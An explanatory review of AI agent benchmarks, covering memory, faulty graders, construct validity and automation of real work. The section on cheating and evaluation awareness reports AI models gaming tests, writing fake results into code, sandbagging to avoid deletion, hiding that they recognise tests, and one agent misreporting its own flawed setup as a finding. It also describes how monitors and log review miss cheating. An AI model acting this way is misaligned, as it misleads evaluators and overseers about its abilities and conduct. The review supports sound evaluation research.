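*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) tested the effect of adding transcripts of recent successful attempts to the prompt on database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. On the database tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 19% to 78% with 64 transcripts, but Qwen2.5 32B fell from 82% to 71% with four. The smaller Qwen model scored 74% with no transcripts, so Llama may have been learning the expected format as much as how to query a database. Transcripts also take up a lot of space in the prompt. On the operating-system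 tasks, Llama peaked at 50% with 4 to 16 transcripts and fell back to 42% with 32. On the knowledge-graph tasks, 16 transcripts exhausted the computer's memory.

Written lessons are shorter but depend on the agent's judgement of what matters. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten memory methods, including its own, ReMem, which lets the agent prune and reorganise its memories while it works. Across four simulated environments, including one of household chores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 78% of the time with ReMem and 57% with a standard agent loop that stored no procedures. ReMem helped much less on exam-style questions (58%, against 54% without memory), and two other memory methods lowered the score to 48% and 49%. ReMem helped most when the tasks in a dataset were similar.

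What agents stored also affected their scores. When Wei and colleagues kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, a method that only retrieves similar past tasks fell from 46% to 27% on simulated science experiments. ReMem, which can discard unhelpful memories, rose from 62% to 69%.

Programs preserve a method exactly, which can greatly help a model reuse it. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a computational problem, then the answer, and then the same problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 6% of the new versions after seeing only the answer, but 94% when it also got an explanation and working code. All seven models scored at least 32 points higher with the explanation and code.

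Another part of AhaBench tests whether a model can work out a method itself, without being given one as in that experiment. The model works through a series of mysteries by asking questions, and after each one it sees the solution and an example of good questioning. Of five models, only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved when given a new mystery, from 24 to 37 points out of 100.

### When memory misleads

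These tests show how often memory as a whole lowered the score, but not how often a particular lesson misled an agent. In Continual Learning Bench, memory lowered the score in 16 of the 72 system-task pairings. Some of these drops are within the margin of error, and none occurred in the database, radio or sales tasks.

The clearest case is poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) when the researchers reset it before every hand. It won only 115 with its own notes but 340 with the full history, so the drop came from the notes rather than the experience itself. The opponent's style changes four times during the task, and Sonnet probably applied notes about one style to the next.

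An agent can also draw a lesson from too little evidence. In the sales task, one agent decided after a single year that it had overestimated sales of a bed in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year with no growth. Its next overall score was almost the same, but it then decided it had underestimated the bed's sales and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a lesson that applies. In the disease task, an agent had seen variables such as family history in earlier studies. When the fifteenth study didn't include those variables, the agent decided that the 28 patient groups they defined were irrelevant and gave every group the same survival estimate.

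Qin and colleagues tested whether relevance is the problem by giving agents cards with lessons from either the same stream or an unrelated one. Relevant cards improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered their average score over the 30 minutes. With Sonnet, relevant cards made the first solutions worse but raised the average score. Final solutions were about equally good with either set, except that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with the relevant cards. In one run, very specific cards kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of forecasting model.

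### Learning that ends with the conversation

The best result on Continual Learning Bench came from a model that reread its own history. The model's weights didn't change, so it would have to start again in a new conversation. An agent that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game would also have to start again, unless its harness saved the rules. Even changes to the weights can be temporary, since the ARC systems that train on each puzzle discard those changes before starting the next one.

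*CL-bench* (2026), which has almost the same name as Continual Learning Bench, tests only temporary learning. The model must apply new knowledge, such as an unfamiliar system of rules, from a document it is given. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original experiments, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tried twelve methods on the same benchmark and found that they did little better than putting the whole document in the prompt.

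Forgetting can't explain those failures, because the document was in the model's context. Storing a rule more carefully won't help a model that can't apply it even when the rule is in its context.

### Notes or new weights

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn enough through notes and retrieval or needs changes to its weights. Wu and colleagues argue for leaving the weights alone on practical grounds, because frequently retraining a large model is too expensive, while updating its prompt or memory is cheap. Wei and colleagues' results support this approach for streams of similar tasks.

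Others want to change the model itself. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues train it through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, while Jessy Lin and colleagues update a sparse set of its parameters. A model that has learned a lesson this way doesn't need to find the right note or fit it into a context window. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the discovery of this problem to 1989 experiments on neural networks. Later methods reduce forgetting by leaving the main weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

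The evidence doesn't yet settle the dispute, because researchers have mostly tested the two approaches differently. Asawa and colleagues point out that weight-changing methods are usually evaluated on how well a model predicts text, absorbs given facts or does a new task after training on examples of it. The experiments on task streams described above all left the weights fixed.

Sonnet gained less with notes than with its full history, which suggests that notes lose useful information. Updating the model's weights by training on past tasks might preserve that information. But the agent in the disease task had relevant evidence and decided that it didn't apply, and training would fix that only if it also taught the model when a lesson applies. Continual Learning Bench and AhaBench both accept systems that update their weights, so researchers could compare such training directly with notes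 and retrieval.

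## Cheating, faulty graders and models that recognise a test

A test score can be wrong because the grader passes bad work or fails good work, or because the agent earned credit by breaking the task's rules. It can also be a poor guide to how the agent will behave in real use if the agent recognises the test. Researchers have documented all three problems.

### Graders that pass the wrong agents

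*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 widely used benchmarks and presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first criterion, task validity, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. The second, outcome validity, is that a passing grade means the agent solved the task. The rest covers reporting, such as whether developers publish their code, disclose known flaws and compare scores with simple baselines.

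The checklist was applied to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known case is τ-bench. In 38% of its original airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

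| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
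| CVE-Bench (security), before repair | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores about 32 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and Zhu and colleagues don't report that any model got it that way. But the 31 points for KernelBench come from checking code that an AI system had written. Errors can also lower scores. On OSWorld's Chrome tasks, changes to websites lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

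The ARC-AGI puzzles are much less exposed to this problem, because a grid either matches the answer or doesn't. Grading gets harder as tasks become more like office work, where many results may be acceptable and a program has to recognise all of them.

### What the logs revealed

Scores also don't show how an agent got its result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, completing 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

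Some agents had passed without doing the work. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight logged cases. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests.

The failures varied just as much. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, though the second would cost a real customer money. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle that wasn't its fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would probably have failed anyway, so 40% is an upper limit on the share of failures these obstacles caused.

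The logs also revealed a mistake in Kapoor and colleagues' own study. One agent they tested came from τ-bench's official code, and its prompt included worked examples from the benchmark's own tasks. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to throw out the results.

### How often models cheat

Cheating, which researchers often call reward hacking, is earning credit in a way the task doesn't allow. For example, an agent might look up the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination".

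Whether something is cheating depends on the rules. An OSWorld agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script breaks no rule, even though the designers expected it to use the mouse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a lot.

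Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December. The company does private testing for AI developers but pays for these public tests itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

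The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is weak evidence of a real difference. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Cheating rates are much higher on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists Opus 5.5 at 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 in second place at 39%, and Grok at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. We therefore can't use either set of rates to work out what share of a model's successes on, say, OSWorld were dishonest.

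An agent's opportunities to cheat also depend on which actions it can take. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, a model can only press a few keys and click on cells. METR's agents can run commands and write programs, which makes their tasks more realistic but gives them more ways to avoid the intended work.

### One set of runs, three scores

Once evaluators find the cheating runs, they have to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts 60 short tasks and 40 long ones, once each. It honestly completes 54 short tasks and 4 long ones, cheats on 24 long ones and fails the rest.

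| Cheating runs count as | Score on all tasks | Score on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 58% | 10% |
| Missing data | 76% | 25% |
| Successes | 82% | 70% |

Counting the 24 runs as failures can understate the agent's ability, and counting them as successes can overstate it. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Treating the runs as missing also distorts the result, because it removes more than half of the long tasks and lets the short ones dominate the overall score. If the agent had completed a quarter of the missing tasks without cheating, in line with its record on the other long tasks, its overall score would be 64%, not 76%. Even 64% may be too high, because an agent probably cheats most on tasks it can't otherwise do.

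The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks. When that isn't practical, evaluators can at least publish all three figures, as METR did, to show the uncertainty.

### Models that recognise a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure.

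A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Its reviewers, who could inspect the model's internal activity, concluded that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model's conduct better or worse.

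*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers increased it. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are.

OpenAI found the opposite in a study of whether models respect warnings. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases from real use.

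A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The study matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but it shows that recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that the test was still useful for comparing models.

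Good conduct in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the investigation that followed, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

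Misconduct in a test is harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. OpenAI's result is a reason not to assume that models misbehave as often in real use as they do in tests.

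Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench, but an agent that suspects it is in a simulation might treat suppliers differently than it would treat real ones.

### Why it matters less for tests of ability

A model can't solve a puzzle that is too hard for it just by recognising that it is being tested. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 or OSWorld is therefore good evidence of ability even if the model recognised the test, as long as it didn't cheat. But recognising the test can make cheating more likely. Hobbhahn describes models that searched for the grading program and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

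A low score is less reliable because a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible in its 2026 risk report that a model would underperform to improve its chances of release, to reduce monitoring, or because people had told it to.

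A model has little obvious reason to score low on purpose in a game or a spreadsheet. The risk is greater in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could lead a developer to restrict the model. METR's measurements of how much AI could speed up AI research are closer to that kind of test than ARC-AGI-3 is.

### What the remedies miss

Hidden tasks keep developers from training on the answers and agents from looking them up. Models can still practise on similar tasks and become familiar with the format, as Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code suggests. Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find. Users were able to report about 300 problems with OSWorld only because its tasks were public.

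In programming tests, evaluators can also hide from the agent some of the checks its code must pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. A language model that reviewed the agents' work was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden checks added little.

Less obvious cheating is hard to find by reviewing logs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found many more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On pass/fail tasks, honest success and successful cheating get the same score, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms.

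Having people confirm each flagged run, as NIST did, removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the software missed. AISI therefore treats its own rates as lower bounds. Reading the models' reasoning helps only a little, because they often wrote nothing about the cheating step. Asking them afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. It is just as easy to miss when a model recognises a test. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

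Repeated runs reduce the role of luck and reveal unreliable agents, but they don't correct faults in the grader. On τ-bench, the agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of airline tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38% and it looks perfectly consistent.

Publishing the harness and the cost lets other researchers repeat a test and judge whether a score was worth the money. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the accuracies differed by only two points. But they also found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, so repeating a test exactly may mean testing a different model. Developers also often don't publish enough. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the card's main results depend on internal harnesses,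 large budgets or settings that outsiders can't use, and that this is common across the industry.

None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test. To prevent that, developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has models continue real, anonymised conversations, while another model simulates the responses of their tools. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test, and newer models are better at spotting them. OpenAI also compares test results with behaviour in real use, but that evidence is available only once people are using the model, and routine use may not reveal rare failures.

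## Whether the scores show one general ability that carries over to work

Even when a model doesn't cheat and the grader is accurate, a score measures performance only on the tasks in the test. People often infer general capability from the score, and then infer from general capability that the model can do a job. The first inference requires that scores on different tests rise together because the tests measure something in common. The second requires that this common factor also matters for work that no benchmark contains.

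Whether the scores show one general ability and whether that ability carries over to work are both questions of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews how 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences handle construct validity. According to the review, a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading if the test has low construct validity.

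### One number for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines results from 41 benchmarks, which lets researchers compare models from different years even though individual benchmarks saturate.

Few models have scores on every test, so the index has to link the tests through overlapping results. Suppose one group of models has scores on tests A and B, and another has scores on B and C. No model has scores on both A and C, but the results on B put both groups and all three tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares this approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

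According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

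Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

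This autumn Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. GPT-6 Astra's score probably rose by three points because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in.

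The index can't show that models have one general ability, because its formula assumes this by giving each model a single C. Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but the order changed by subject when Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

### Factor analyses

Factor analysis tests the assumption more directly. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across models, then look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

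*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Earlier studies found more than one factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found that one factor alone did not fit the results well. The best fit combined a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, with a weaker factor for specialised knowledge and for reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The tasks linked to the language-modelling factor mostly measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so a factor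 can reflect a shared way of testing as well as a shared ability.

Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to agree (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities to agree less (discriminant validity). A strong general factor is good evidence for the first part of construct validity but counts against the second. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks. If tests of coding, science and long documents all follow the same factor closely, they differ less than their labels suggest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* draws this conclusion from its own result and argues for tests of more basic cognitive abilities.

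The strength of the general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Language models' ratings in Pokémon battles correlated only moderately with their scores on other benchmarks, so an analysis with more tests of that kind would probably find a weaker general factor.

### Why scores can rise together without a common ability

A general factor can appear in test scores even if models have no general ability. In an invented example, developers release four models in each of three years and test each one on translation and geometry. The average score on each test is 20% in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. Within each year, one model scores five points above average on both tests, one scores five points below on both, and the other two score above average on one test and below on the other.

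Among models from the same year, translation and geometry scores have zero correlation, so a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Across all twelve models, the correlation is 0.96, and a single factor explains 98% of the variation. The common cause is the year. In later years, developers may have used more computing power and added training data for both subjects. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly among children of different ages.

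*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines this problem in real scores. The scores in its table of models and benchmarks rise over time, so any analysis has to separate correlated improvement from a common ability. The table also has systematic gaps, because developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and the newest benchmarks did not exist when the oldest models came out.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which divides each result into a general part and a part specific to the benchmark. This shows how much a benchmark adds to what the others already reveal. It doesn't identify the cause of the general part, which could still be release date or compute. Comparing AI models with similar release dates and compute would help identify the cause, and training a model on one skill and testing it on the others would help more.

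If scores on different benchmarks rise together because models have become better at reasoning in general, models should also improve at work that no benchmark covers. They may not if the scores rise together because developers train on everything that has a benchmark. The cause matters much less for predicting a new model's score on another popular benchmark.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

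Epoch AI has tested this on its employees' regular tasks. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early trial in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work, and every attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed data and wrote an article that looked acceptable on the surface, but the article had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Another agent, asked to move an article from Google Docs to a website, had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of managing the writing task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the start of 2029.

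*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the trial to five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning. A model has to gather context and use tools, and graders apply the same checklist they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with 65%.

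A 65% score doesn't mean the models did 65% of the work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every submission if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while the staff designer made a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is consistent with METR's results on work that needs judgement.

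In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in the title, which have the highest general scores on the ECI. None met the employee standard, so a top general score was not enough for this work. However, the trial covers only one organisation, whose staff write the tasks and judge the results.

The trial also leaves out some work that AI can already do at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once models master them, models could take over a growing share of the work while still failing every remaining task.

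### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for paying clients on Upwork. Experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the 10 November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news report *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

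With 240 projects, sampling error is about three percentage points. Fable 5.2's lead is much larger than that, but Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by only one project. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects and Astra 20.8%, though Fable 5.2's ECI is only five points higher. This is consistent with the index, because the ECI's formula gives a slope of about 0.2 for that difference, close to ARC-AGI's.

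Better test conditions explain part of the rise since 2025. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements to the software and time limit, so most of the later rise probably came from better models.

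Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older AI models. On newer models, it ranked the agents well but passed far too much work, giving GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture of the room from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is crude, and the agents that serve as judges are weak at operating 3D software.

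The projects also show that METR's scale doesn't extend to all work, because a time horizon has little meaning where a task's length doesn't predict how hard it is for an agent. In the July results, agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a professional can do quickly.

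### GDPval and the reasons measures disagree

OpenAI's GDPval tests a wider range of occupations. It covers 44 that involve a lot of digital work, from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a price list. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%.

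OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain shows progress but not how close GPT-6.2 Astra is to professional standards.

In OpenAI's data on its own research, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

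| Measure | Work and average human time | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Research, writing, design and similar work | Meets every requirement for an employee | No model passed (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia; 29 hours | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Tasks given to agents; 2 to 4 hours | Completed unaided, by OpenAI's estimate | 46% (October 2026) |
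| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations; 7 hours | Preferred to a professional's work, or tied | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law; 2 hours | An AI judge checks facts against a list | 30% (February 2026) |

Much of the disagreement between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the different kinds of work they test. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, which suit language models. A typical Remote Labor Index project might involve making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations, and models are generally weaker at images, video and sound than at text.

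The standard for success matters just as much. The same work could win on GDPval and fail Epoch AI's evaluation, because a GDPval expert can prefer a model's quotation to a professional's even if both contain a mistake, whereas Epoch AI rejects any submission that misses a requirement.

How tasks are selected and revised also affects the score. The APEX-Agents team revised tasks to make them harder for models. OpenAI's researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, so 46% isn't the share of all research work that agents could do.

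Finally, the tests supply different amounts of context. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent everything it needs and require one finished result. APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. None of the three lets the agent ask a client follow-up questions, and none includes a company's wider policies or plans. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do. They don't expect them to mean that AI can replace whole jobs. The losses that AI-run businesses made in Andon Labs' December trial fit this view, since running a business consists largely of deciding what to do next.

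In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects will concentrate in a few fields, so their test covers 11, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track where the best models are most valuable, but it makes the score less informative about general capability because the test leaves out much of the ordinary work a general worker should be able to do.

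### Three definitions of AGI

Whether any of these results amounts to artificial general intelligence depends on the definition. Chollet's criterion is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 meets this standard for small grid games, if efficiency means actions taken during play. But the criterion covers every such skill, and ARC Prize itself considers the test too narrow to establish that. Epoch AI's design task is a possible counterexample, because Fable 5.1 failed to pick up a graphic style from many examples. The comparison with the staff designer isn't entirely fair, since the designer probably had much more practice with that style. Current systems are therefore not AGI by Chollet's criterion, although it has become harder to find skills they can't learn efficiently.

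*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposes a profile of ten equally weighted abilities from a theory of human cognition, including reasoning, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. It compares a model with a well-educated adult on each one. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored near zero on storing long-term memories.

The agent tests can't provide a new total score, because most of them combine several of the ten abilities. The ARC-AGI results suggest that reasoning about unfamiliar problems has improved a lot. Long-term memory is probably still the weakest ability, since the agents on Continual Learning Bench gained most when they reread their full history and stored nothing in their weights. Under this definition, the newest models would score well above GPT-5 but still fall short of a full score.

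An average can also hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 100% on nine of ten abilities and zero on long-term memory would average 90%, even though it would have to relearn its job every day. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article cites an alternative score that penalises such gaps and lowers GPT-5's result from 57% to about 24%.

The third kind of definition is based on economic output. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro would have met the second half of this definition, read literally, in February, when it beat professionals in 60% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, no agent meets it yet, because the best one succeeds on fewer than half the projects. Neither test covers physical work or long relationships with clients, and a system is not "highly autonomous" if someone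 has to check its work every time. Epoch AI's trial is the best evidence on autonomy, and no model passed it.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick uses a narrower definition of AGI, which is an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out most jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how reliably it does it.

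### What an easy failure and a hard success can establish

Success on hard problems doesn't guarantee that a model can solve easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, solved an open problem in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary members of the public can play. A teacher can reasonably assume that a student who solves a hard algebra problem can also solve the easy ones, because people usually learn the easy material first and use it to solve the hard problems.

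One success on a hard task shows that a system can do that task in that set-up, as long as it didn't cheat or recall the answer. Failures elsewhere don't refute this. But the success doesn't show that the system can do easier tasks, or even the same task again.

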